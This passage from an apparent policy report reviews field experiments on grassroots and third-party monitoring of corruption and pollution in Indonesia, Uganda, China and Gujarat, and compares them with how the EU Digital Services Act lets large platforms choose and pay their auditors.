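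Comment forms reduced missing expenditures by 5 to 9 percentage points when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, missing expenditures were slightly but not significantly higher than in villages with neither treatment. For the road alone, 17.9 per cent of the money was missing where schools distributed the forms and 27.8 per cent where neighbourhood heads did.

Only one of the six estimates for the school route has a p-value below 0.05, though three others are below 0.10. The evidence for a difference between the two routes is somewhat stronger, with p-values from 0.006 to 0.119 depending on the method.

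Villagers also rated the project slightly higher when neighbourhood heads had handed out the forms than when schools had. The average ratings were 0.43 and 0.39, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the better ratings came from the villages with more money missing. Olken infers that the heads gave the forms to people likely to praise the project. Villagers may also have been less frank when an official handed them the form. In both cases, people close to the project would have influenced the check on it.

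This account fits invitations without comment forms less well. The route made no clear difference to their effect on theft and did not significantly change who came to the meetings. If neighbourhood heads had favoured the project's supporters, their invitations might have drawn a different crowd. However, the researchers classified attendees by their standing in the village, not by whether they supported its head, so they could have missed such a change.

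*Chief for a Day*, a field experiment in Sierra Leone, compared development projects run by local elites with projects run by randomly selected villagers. It found little evidence that the elites captured project resources, and it found that they managed projects better than the villagers did. However, the experiment did not vary who checked the projects, and a competent manager may still interfere with a check on their own work.

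Distributing the forms properly is easy, and it matters outside villages too. A company that collects complaints about its own AI system can decide which users see the form, much as the neighbourhood heads decided which villagers received one.

### Villagers and auditors together

Olken's averages for the participation treatments combine villages that expected an audit with villages that did not. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) separated them in *Monitoring Corruption: Can Top-down Monitoring Crowd-Out Grassroots Participation?*, a reanalysis of the same data. They merged the two participation treatments into one and divided the villages by audit and by route of distribution. The average share of road money missing was then:

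| | Neither participation treatment | Through schools | Through neighbourhood heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 30.3% | 21.2% | 30.5% |
| Audit | 19.2% | 20.1% | 18.2% |

Gonzalez and colleagues compared villages within the same subdistrict and found that participation organised through schools reduced missing expenditures by 8.3 percentage points in villages without an audit, but had no detectable effect in villages with one. In a direct comparison of the two checks, school-based participation alone reduced missing expenditures by 7.1 points and an audit alone by 7.8, while villages with both did no better than villages with only one.

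The effect in unaudited villages has reasonable support, with a p-value below 0.05. The claim that audits remove this effect has much weaker support, because it depends on the difference between audited and unaudited villages. That difference has a p-value of 0.09 in the main version and 0.24 after adjusting for the engineering teams that measured the roads. When the measure includes ancillary works such as culverts, the school route reduced missing expenditures by 9.0 points without an audit and 4.6 points with one, a difference with a p-value of about 0.5.

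The groups are also small, since dividing 477 villages into six cells leaves about 80 in each. Gonzalez and colleagues chose this division more than a decade after Olken published the original results, and a data set that researchers can divide in many ways will produce some large gaps by chance. They had a good reason to focus on the school route, since Olken had already found signs of capture in the other one. But when they included both routes, the effect in unaudited villages shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer significant.

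### The cost of each check

Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that participation through schools has a net benefit of $714 per village, almost three times the $245 from an audit. They take over Olken's figures for the benefits of the audit and the officials' losses, and replace the cost of the audit with $31 for villagers' time:

1,213 − 468 − 31 = $714

This assumes that the invitations and forms cost nothing. In the experiment, snacks for the extra guests cost $5 or $8 per meeting, or $15 to $24 over three meetings. Someone also had to print the forms, collect them from the boxes and summarise them. The total is probably still less than the $335 for an audit.

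The assumed benefit of $1,213 is more doubtful. It comes almost entirely from longer-lasting roads, but in Olken's results invitations protected wages, not materials. Protecting wages benefits labourers but does not make a road last longer. If participation through schools also mainly protected wages, its net benefit would be far below $714.

Participation may have been better than audits at limiting nepotism, but the evidence is mixed. Audits appeared to lead officials to give more jobs to their relatives, while Gonzalez and colleagues found no such increase from participation in unaudited villages. One possible reason is that villagers can see who gets the jobs and may want one themselves. However, Olken's analysis of the full sample found that comment forms did increase employment among relatives of the project's head.

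### Why villagers might leave the work to auditors

Gonzalez and colleagues argue that villagers made less effort when they knew an auditor was coming. The records of the meetings support this in part:

| Effect of the participation treatments, per meeting | No audit | Audit | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ordinary villagers attending | 13.0 | 10.5 | 0.244 |
| Extra ordinary villagers speaking | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.117 |
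| Extra problems raised | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.057 |
| Chance of discussing a corruption problem, in percentage points | +2.7 | +2.6 | 0.945 |
| Chance of serious action, in percentage points | +2.1 | −1.3 | 0.013 |

The clearest difference between the two groups is in serious action. Gonzalez and colleagues also write that villagers facing an audit were significantly less likely to raise corruption-related problems, but their main estimates of this are almost identical for both groups.

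Serious action was too rare to explain the fall in theft directly. Its likelihood rose by 2.1 percentage points per meeting, or about 6 points over three meetings. If each village that acted reduced its missing expenditures by 18 points, as in Olken's rough calculation, the average fall would be about 1 point, not 8.3. Most of the effect would have to come from officials who feared what might happen at the meetings.

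To explain why an audit might discourage villagers, Gonzalez and colleagues propose a model of "non-pivotal participation", in which people stay away because they think their presence will not change the outcome. A villager takes part if

λ + (φ₁ − φ₀) × ξ ≥ c

where ξ is what an honestly built road is worth to the villager, c is the cost of taking part and λ is the personal satisfaction of having helped. The chance that corruption is prevented is φ₁ if the villager takes part and φ₀ if not. The difference φ₁ − φ₀ is therefore the villager's own influence on the result. An audit discourages participation if it makes this difference smaller.

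An example with invented numbers shows how an audit can discourage villagers from taking part. Suppose the road is worth $10 to a villager, taking part costs $2, and the satisfaction of taking part is worth $1. Without an audit, the villager believes that taking part raises the chance that the road is built honestly from 30 to 45 per cent. The expected benefit is 1 + 0.15 × 10, or $2.50, which exceeds the cost, so the villager goes to the meeting. With an audit, the villager expects a chance of 80 per cent without their help and 85 per cent with it. The expected benefit falls to 1 + 0.05 × 10, or $1.50, so the villager stays at home. The audit makes it more likely that the road is built honestly, but it reduces the difference that any one villager can make.

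The free-rider problem appears in the same inequality. In a village of 2,500 adults, one person's influence is small even without an audit, so most people will take part only if λ is large or c is small. The model does not include the private gain to a labourer who might recover unpaid wages.

Gonzalez and colleagues considered other reasons participation might fall. An audit could change villagers' fear of retaliation, but outside auditors should make people feel safer and more willing to speak. Audited roads could be less valuable to villagers at the same level of theft, but measures of spending and construction quality gave little sign of this. Less public-spirited villages could have received the audits, but the audits were assigned at random.

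But they could not observe how much influence villagers thought they had, so the model is plausible but nobody has tested it directly. Audits may also have stopped the kinds of theft that villagers could stop, leaving villagers less to prevent even if they tried just as hard.

The peer-reviewed journal *Economic Development and Cultural Change* has since published the reanalysis (2025), according to lead researcher Robert M. Gonzalez's Georgia Tech page.

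Gonzalez and colleagues state that the data cannot settle whether audits and grassroots monitoring are substitutes or complements. The government's auditors followed the same procedure in every village that expected an audit, whether or not its residents had received invitations and forms. The experiment can therefore show how villagers respond to auditors, but not the reverse. In particular, it did not test a system in which complaints decide where auditors go or what they examine. A villager's complaint could matter more in such a system because an auditor would be available to act on it.

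## When reports by citizens and campaign groups change behaviour

Olken expected grassroots monitoring to work better for medical care than for roads. Researchers have tested this twice in Uganda, with very different results. Three experiments in China examined what happens when a campaign group or volunteers send their findings to officials, the public or both.

### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

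In the mid-2000s, about half the staff of rural Ugandan clinics were absent on a typical day, and patients waited more than two hours. In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) randomly chose 25 of 50 clinics for a community monitoring programme. According to *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, local organisations held one meeting with residents, one with clinic staff, and one with both groups, who agreed on a plan to improve care. The organisations also presented report cards comparing the clinic with other clinics and with national standards, and returned six months later to review progress.

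After a year, under-five mortality was 33 per cent lower in the treated communities than in the control communities, at 97 deaths per 1,000 live births compared with 144. Staff absence was 13 percentage points lower than the control group's 47 per cent. Four years after the programme began, under-five mortality was still 23 per cent lower.

The report cards may have been essential. In a second trial, at 25 other clinics, the researchers held the same meetings without the cards, and care did not improve, although a trial that small can easily miss a moderate effect. Residents who had seen report cards mostly planned to tackle things that staff or patients could change themselves, such as absences and opening hours, while those without cards mostly asked for things that only someone else could supply, such as more funding.

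Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2016), in *Power to the people?*, reanalysed the data from the original 50 clinics and reproduced the published results. The evidence that staff behaved better and that more people used the clinics was robust, but the evidence that child deaths fell was weaker. One of the organisations that ran the programme had already been active in some of the study areas. When Donato and Garcia Mosqueira accounted for this, the effects on child deaths and children's weight became smaller and less significant. They also questioned the reported rise in vaccination, because the treated areas had higher vaccination rates before the programme started.

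### A larger trial with much smaller effects

In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (2026), Raffler, Posner and Parkerson tested a programme closely modelled on the first one, ten years later and on a larger scale. Their analysis covers 187 health centres in 16 districts and 7,288 households.

Earlier accounts, such as VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* (2019), report 376 centres because the full experiment had four groups. One group received the whole programme, one received only the report cards and community meetings, one received only the joint meeting between residents and staff, and one received nothing. The 2026 article leaves out the 189 centres that received part of the programme because Raffler and colleagues found that including them would not change the conclusions.

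Twenty months after the programme reached the centres, treatment quality was 0.070 standard deviations higher than in the control group, and patient satisfaction was 0.077 higher. Both gains are well below 0.2, which is itself a small effect by a common rule of thumb. The most tangible gain was that treated centres were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs. When that measure is excluded, the gain in treatment quality is no longer statistically significant.

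Nothing else improved. Residents did not watch the staff more closely, staff did not feel more pressure, people did not use the centres more, and children were no healthier and no less likely to die. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects on most of these outcomes. The evidence on staff pressure is weaker because it comes from one set of answers per centre instead of thousands of households.

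### Three channels from a meeting to better health

Raffler and colleagues distinguish three channels through which such a programme could work:

- Citizen pressure: residents learn that their clinic is doing badly, watch the staff and complain, and the staff work harder as a result.
- Utilisation: the meetings remind people that the clinic exists or lead them to trust it, so more of them seek care there, even if the care itself is no better.
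- A direct effect on staff: health workers see their own clinic's results or feel that someone is watching, and they improve before anyone complains.

Their results fit only the direct effect on staff, and some further evidence supports this explanation. The organisers invited local government officials to the meetings, and where officials came, the gain in treatment quality nearly doubled, although residents did no more monitoring there than elsewhere. Unlike patients, these officials can discipline health workers. But their attendance was not randomly assigned, and they may have gone to places where clinics were already improving. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance.

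The deterrence condition helps explain why the residents' new knowledge had so little effect. Report cards might make it more likely that someone notices poor work, but the expected penalty stays close to zero if residents cannot punish anyone. Proof is also hard to get. When a clinic runs out of medicine, a patient cannot tell whether a nurse stole it or the government never delivered it. A rejected job applicant has a similar problem when the employer can blame the software and the vendor can blame the employer.

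Fewer than 20 per cent of households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings. Raffler and colleagues doubt that low awareness was the main problem, because about 100 people attended the average community meeting, which should have been enough to put pressure on a small clinic.

### Why the two Ugandan trials differ

Raffler and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the state of health care before the programme. Under-five mortality in Uganda halved between 2006 and 2016. Bringing more sick people into clinics can save more lives where many children die of treatable illnesses and few sick people visit a clinic than where most already go.

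To support this, they compare their results with those of similar health programmes. The comparison covers the two Ugandan trials and studies by Christensen and colleagues (2021) in Sierra Leone, Mohanan and colleagues (2020) in India, and Arkedis and colleagues (2021) in Indonesia and Tanzania. In the table, "no" means no statistically significant improvement.

| Country and start of programme | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births at the start | More citizen pressure | More use of clinics | Better treatment | Fewer child deaths |
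|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | no | no | no | not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | no | no | no | not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | no | no | yes | no |
| India (Uttar Pradesh), 2016 | 78 | not reported | yes | not reported | no |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | no | yes | no | yes |

Clinic use rose only in the three places with the highest child mortality, and child deaths fell in two of them. According to the article's introduction, child deaths also fell in the Indian trial, but this contradicts the article's own table. Only the first Ugandan trial found more citizen pressure, the mechanism that had made these programmes popular.

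The larger Ugandan trial also gives the theory some support. Child deaths fell significantly in the areas where child mortality had been highest at the start. The theory requires that people in such areas also used the clinics more, but the researchers' two accounts differ on whether they did. VoxDev reported no increase in use among centres with mortality similar to that in the first trial, while the 2026 article reports an increase among centres with above-median mortality.

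The explanation is plausible but far from established. The six trials also differ in size, design and country, so they cannot isolate the effect of baseline conditions. Chance may also have contributed, since estimates from only 50 clinics have a wide margin of error and the first trial's estimated effect on child deaths was strikingly large.

The comparison covers only health programmes and does not pool the results into one estimate. For other public services, including schools, Raffler and colleagues list four studies that found weak effects, Olken's among them, and six with more promising results.

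### Public ratings of Chinese cities

China's central government sets environmental rules and relies on local governments to carry them out. Since 2008, cities have had to publish information about pollution, such as which firms broke the limits and how the city handled complaints. Many did this badly, and checking them was slow. The Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese campaign group, scores cities from 0 to 100 on how well they publish this information. A city that fully obeys the rules earns 60 points, and it can earn the other 40 by making the information easy to find and use.

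Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, tested whether publishing the ratings made cities comply more with central mandates. They scored 50 cities that the group had not rated before. The group published the scores of 25 cities, chosen at random, and the researchers sent reports to those cities' environmental bureaus. The scores of the other 25 stayed secret.

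Within a year the average score rose from 39.9 to 48.8 in the publicly rated cities and from 39.8 to 41.5 in the others. The estimated effect was 7.3 points (p < 0.01) in the first year and 6.9 points (p = 0.06) in the second. The rated cities still averaged only 53.4 in the second year, short of full compliance. The scores measure openness about pollution, not pollution itself.

Anderson and colleagues deliberately picked cities they expected to respond, so a typical city might improve less. But cities in the control group also improved when another city in their province received a public rating. This narrowed the gap between the groups, so the experiment probably understates the effect on the cities it covered.

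The public hardly reacted. Social media posts and news coverage about pollution did not consistently increase, and the evidence of more petitions was weak. None of the 20 city officials the researchers interviewed described significant public pressure over these rules, but all had received orders from higher levels of government to disclose more. Anderson and colleagues infer that the ratings worked by making it easier for those higher levels to spot disobedience. The interviews only partly support this, because only five of the ten officials in rated cities knew about the rating programme.

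In their mathematical model, a local government disobeys with probability

c / (e × δ)

where c is what it costs the central government to check, δ is the harm that disobedience does to the central government through public discontent, and e is the share of that harm it can undo by enforcing the rule. The central government checks only if it expects to recover at least the cost of checking, so cheaper checks make disobedience riskier. Take invented values of 2 for c, 0.5 for e and 10 for δ. The local government then disobeys 40 per cent of the time, and if a campaign group's rating halves the cost of checking, this falls to 20 per cent. The formula holds only when e × δ is greater than c. If the central government cannot enforce the rule at all, e is zero, and cheaper information changes nothing.

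### Volunteers who tested the water

Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt (2021), in *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China by supporting government action*, compared the effects of informing governments and informing the public. They studied 160 small urban waterways in Jiangsu province that the authorities had listed as "black and smelly" and due for a clean-up.

An environmental group trained about three local volunteers for each of 80 waterways, chosen at random from 160. The volunteers tested the water twice a month for 15 months with inexpensive kits. For 20 waterways the results went only to governments, for 20 only to the public, and for 40 to both. County, city and provincial authorities received quarterly reports that ranked the waterways. To inform the public, the volunteers put up 8 to 10 posters near each waterway. The other 80 waterways had no volunteers and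 served as the control group.

Professional laboratories measured the outcome. Pollution was 19 per cent lower where governments had received the results, although the estimate is compatible with anything from 1 to 37 per cent. The posters had no detectable effect on water quality, littering or residents' efforts to get the water cleaned.

The posters were a poor test of publicity, though, because few people noticed them. About 11 per cent of residents near waterways with posters said they learned about water quality from community notices, compared with 12 per cent in the control group. People scanned the QR codes on each waterway's posters an average of only nine times during the study. In later interviews, 90 per cent of officials said public complaints concerned them, so complaints from the public might have had more influence.

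The volunteer programme cost $103,500, or about $1,300 for each monitored waterway. It was one of six coordinated experiments on outside support for monitoring shared natural resources. Slough and colleagues (2021) analysed the six together and concluded that adopting community monitoring improves the management of common pool resources across contexts.

### Public and private appeals about polluting factories

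In the waterway experiment, volunteers gave governments new information. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) examines a setting where regulators already had the relevant data. The Chinese authorities record the emissions of 24,620 major industrial plants every hour and publish the data, yet more than 33 per cent of these plants broke an emissions limit in 2019.

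The experiment ran for eight months in 2020. When a plant in a treatment group broke a limit, a volunteer complained. For one-seventh of the plants, the volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental bureau. For five-sevenths, the volunteer complained privately, either to the regulator by message, website or hotline, or to the plant by telephone. The last seventh formed the control group.

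Private appeals reduced violations by about 24 per cent and public appeals by about 62 per cent. For every 10,000 plants, this means roughly 94 violations on an average day without appeals, 71 with private appeals and 36 with public ones. Public appeals also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent.

To test whether visibility mattered, the researchers paid a company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the public posts, which otherwise received fewer than one on average. This made regulators about 6 percentage points more likely to reply, up from 15.5 per cent, and nearly 65 per cent more likely to carry out an on-site inspection. It did not lead other citizens to complain more, so the regulators seem to have responded to the visibility itself.

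Conversations with local regulators suggested a reason. The politicians who influenced regulators' careers wanted economic growth, which favoured lenient enforcement. But a protest over pollution could end a regulator's career, so a visible complaint made leniency riskier.

Compliance was also fairly cheap. On their visits, the researchers saw that almost all large polluters already owned the necessary equipment but sometimes switched it off to save energy. G in the deterrence condition was therefore small, and a modest increase in the expected penalty could be enough. The same appeals might achieve less where a firm would have to rebuild its product.

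Regulators could have responded to the appeals by neglecting other plants. The researchers checked this by treating 95 per cent of plants in some cities and 70 per cent in others. Control plants did not clearly pollute more in the cities with more appeals, so there was little sign that regulators had shifted enforcement away from them.

### A recipient with power and a reason to act

One explanation for most of these results is that an outside report changes behaviour when it reaches someone with the power and a reason to act. Ugandan patients had a strong reason but little power. Chinese environmental bureaus could inspect and fine a factory, and a public complaint gave them a reason to do so. In the experiments with city ratings and waterways, higher levels of government had power and targets to meet but lacked reliable information about local conditions.

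Posters did nothing in the waterway experiment, while public posts worked far better than private complaints in the factory experiment. The two kinds of publicity reached different people. The posters were aimed at residents, who had no formal role in managing the water and mostly ignored them. The Weibo posts went straight to the regulator, who could see that others might be watching. Ten likes made a difference because the regulator noticed them, even though there was no real crowd behind them.

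The two experiments' findings about pressure from above are harder to reconcile. In the waterway study, Buntaine and colleagues believe that local officials acted because the province was watching. In the factory study, Buntaine and colleagues warned the regulator in half of the private Weibo messages that the complainant would go to a higher level of government, but this had no detectable effect on the regulator's response. An anonymous warning may be weaker than a ranked report that the province actually receives. Higher authorities could also already see the factories' emissions, so a complaint would have told them little new. But the waterway researchers could not observe how the levels of government dealt with each other, and some local officials may have acted just because they learned which waterways were dirty.

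Two findings do not fully fit the explanation. Private calls to a factory worked about as well as private complaints to its regulator, although callers cannot fine the factory. Managers may have feared that the callers would contact the regulator next. In the first Ugandan trial, residents without formal power apparently changed how health workers behaved. In a small community, embarrassment in front of neighbours may be a sufficient penalty. No experiment has varied the recipient's power while keeping the report and its publicity the same, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

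If it is right, a campaign group that finds bias in a hiring filter should send its evidence to a regulator and announce that it has done so, rather than rely on publicity alone. This would achieve little if the regulator had no reason to act, for example because it had told its staff to close such cases.

### Doubts about other settings

Local officials in China depend on their superiors, not voters, for promotion. Where people can vote officials out or sue a company, informing the public may achieve more than the posters did. But public appeals might achieve less in a democracy, because the regulators in the experiment feared unrest that could end their careers.

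Chinese campaign groups also work within limits. One told Anderson and colleagues that a local government had sued to stop the group's ratings. Another had planned to send thousands of volunteers to check rural drinking water, but the government cancelled the project. The experiments therefore tested only the kinds of monitoring that the authorities tolerated or encouraged.

The people who did the monitoring were not typical citizens either. In the factory experiment, graduate students checked every apparent violation before a volunteer complained. Only 5,366 of the 12,596 apparent violations in the raw data were real, and the rest came from causes such as faulty readings or halted production. Without these checks, more than half of the reports sent to the regulator would have been false alarms. During the same months, other citizens filed about 272,000 pollution complaints, of which only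 2 per cent concerned violations by the monitored plants. Most of the rest were about smells or dirty water near people's homes.

Complaining can also be dangerous for someone without an organisation behind them. *Spatial Analysis of Citizens' Environmental Complaints in China* cites a report that a man in Henan province was beaten in 2021 after he called a hotline about a factory's night-time emissions. The purchased likes are a separate concern because a company could use the same tactic against a competitor, and regulators who discovered it might stop taking public complaints seriously.

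None of the Chinese experiments lasted long enough to show whether the effects persist. The appeals ran for 8 months, the water tests for 15 months and the city ratings for two years after the first publication. The effect of the appeals grew over the first few months and then levelled off without fading, and 78 per cent of the water volunteers carried on unpaid to the end. But the audits in Puerto Rico and the checks on Indian nurses worked at first and then lost their effect. Regulators might also learn to ignore online complaints if no protest follows. The first Ugandan trial has the longest follow-up, at four years, but the organisers repeated the meetings in 2007 and 2008, so it does not show that a single campaign has a lasting effect.

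## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Campaign groups and volunteers work without a contract, so the firm they examine cannot dismiss them. Most professional auditors are chosen by the firm they examine, which also pays their fee and decides whether to hire them again the next year. The firm benefits from a favourable report, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to write one.

A hypothetical example illustrates how strong this conflict of interest can be. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $10,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years. An honest but damaging report that loses the client costs the auditor $50,000. If a false report has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $2.5 million for honesty to be more profitable. A reputation for honesty might attract other clients, but only if outsiders can tell honest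 auditors from lenient ones.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how badly this conflict of interest distorted pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested a way to remove it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

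The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. These safeguards seem to have done little. Plants under the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

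The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. In 240 control plants the old system continued. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- Assignment: the researchers chose an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Payment: the auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
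- Backchecks: engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

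Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at some control plants, which showed how truthful auditors were under the old system. The regulator never saw these results, and they did not affect anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, a survey measured pollution at both treatment and control plants.

### What auditors reported and what plants emitted

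Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 per cent of readings were within the legal limit, but backchecks found that 56 per cent were, so 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance.

The false readings clustered just below the limit. For airborne dust, auditors reported 73 per cent of control plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The backchecks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Auditors were apparently making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. If plants had instead been saving money by cleaning up just enough to pass, the backcheck readings would have clustered just below the limit too.

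Auditors at plants in the treatment group were about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, but they were still not fully honest. They placed 39 per cent of dust readings just below the limit, while backchecks found only 14 per cent in that range.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for treatment and control plants at the same time, and those 15 reported more pollution at their treatment plants than at their control plants. The reform therefore seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than only attracting more honest ones. The difference is less certain after also adjusting for actual pollution (p = 0.12).

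Plants in the treatment group also responded, with pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants, almost entirely because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty control plants account for part of this gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

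The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. When inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the regulator's responses were a closure warning or an order to cut off the plant's electricity, compared with fewer than 10 per cent when pollution was below 1.5 times the limit. In the deterrence condition, honest audits raised the chance of usable proof (q) for every plant, but the penalty (S) was high only for the worst offenders.

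By a rough estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Duflo and colleagues call these numbers far from definitive.

### Why the four changes cannot be separated

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately.

The parts also depend on each other, as the invented auditor shows. Backchecks that raise the chance of exposure from 2 to 20 per cent cut the necessary penalty from $2.5 million to $250,000, but a reputation for leniency still wins clients. With random assignment, the auditor no longer fears losing the client, but the plant can still offer a bribe, and without backchecks the auditor can safely take it. An auditor whose work is never checked can pocket a higher fee, and an assigned auditor cannot afford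 to do the laboratory tests if the fee does not cover them.

There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, pay for accuracy and backchecks. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. The timing is consistent with an effect of the new pay, though something else could have changed at the start of that year. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also reported more accurately at control plants, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there too. No similar evidence isolates the effect of assignment or central payment, the two parts that concern who chooses and pays the auditor.

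The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges that did the backchecks might have started to collude with the auditors.

### How large platforms in the EU hire their auditors

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population visits each month. Many of these services rely heavily on AI, such as the recommender algorithms that choose what each user sees. ChatGPT joined the audited services as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

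The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. The platform selects the auditor and must itself check that the auditor is independent and competent. The two sign a contract that lists the obligations to be audited, and publish it with the report. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, systems and staff, and may not interfere with the methods. It also provides the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. A newly listed service has four months before its first audit period begins, and the report must be complete within a year after that. ChatGPT's first report should therefore be due around the end of 2027.

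Under the Act, as reproduced online in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an auditor's fees may not depend on the result, and the same auditor may not serve a platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor must also promise not to sell the platform non-audit services for 12 months after the audit. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, nevertheless calls these second-party audits because the platforms hire and pay the auditors.

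The EU's rules resemble Gujarat's old system more than the reformed one because, like the old system, they set conditions for independence but let the audited firm choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat's three-year limit on working for one client was stricter than the EU's ten-year limit. The EU bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but a platform that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

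### What reviewers found in the audit reports

The first audit reports, which covered 19 platforms and search engines, came out at the end of 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had carried out 17 of the audits, as Albert (2025) notes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including some of the most important, because the European Commission was investigating them and might hold evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for skipping them. Albert suspects that auditors feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

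The platforms also supplied much of the standard they were audited against. Under its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, and in its report EY made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which Holznagel considers surprisingly generous to offenders. He found no case in which EY told Meta that its reading of the law was wrong.

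EY stated that it gave no opinion or assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

Auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence may have put their clients at a disadvantage. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. KPMG wrote that it could not establish whether TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the year, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY wrote that it had validated how YouTube tells minors from adults but published no accuracy figures, and YouTube passed. Four reports by two firms are too few to prove a pattern, and Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions, so the auditors may have done tests that do not appear in them.

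The social network X is the clearest suspected case of a platform shopping for a lenient auditor. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the second round. Of the 19 services, only X and the online marketplace AliExpress changed auditors. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. Albert asks whether companies have already captured the audits, but X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU audit rules in other fields require companies to change auditors periodically.

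An auditor does not always lose its client after a harsh report. FTI rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for a second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Despite this finding, Pornhub still refused to introduce age verification across its site.

None of these reviews could measure how often auditors wrongly reported compliance, because nobody systematically repeated the auditors' tests. The closest thing to such a check came from campaign groups. The Act requires large platforms to offer recommendations not based on profiling (the analysis of a user's personal data). The groups pointed out that on Facebook and Instagram, users' choice of this option did not persist. According to Holznagel, EY did not mention this as a problem.

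### Evidence from other industries

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed how audits work in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, to draw lessons for AI. In every scheme they examined where the audited firm selects and pays the auditor, an official body must first accredit the auditor. They warn that if the firm also decides the audit's scope and what the auditor can access, and little happens after the audit, the result may be no better than the firm checking itself.

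Research on vehicle inspections supports this concern. When car owners can choose who inspects their vehicles, they favour lenient inspectors, and testing stations that fail cars lose customers. Stations with more opportunities to sell the owner other services were also more likely to pass cars that broke emissions limits. The best-known case of a conflict of interest from selling other services is Arthur Andersen, which earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron before Enron's accounting scandal.

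Changing auditors regularly can make audits stricter, but each new auditor has to learn how the client's systems work. A study of almost 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. The time needed to learn a client's systems matters for AI, where just understanding how a platform's data fits together can take a long time. Studies of compulsory rotation in financial auditing have had mixed results.

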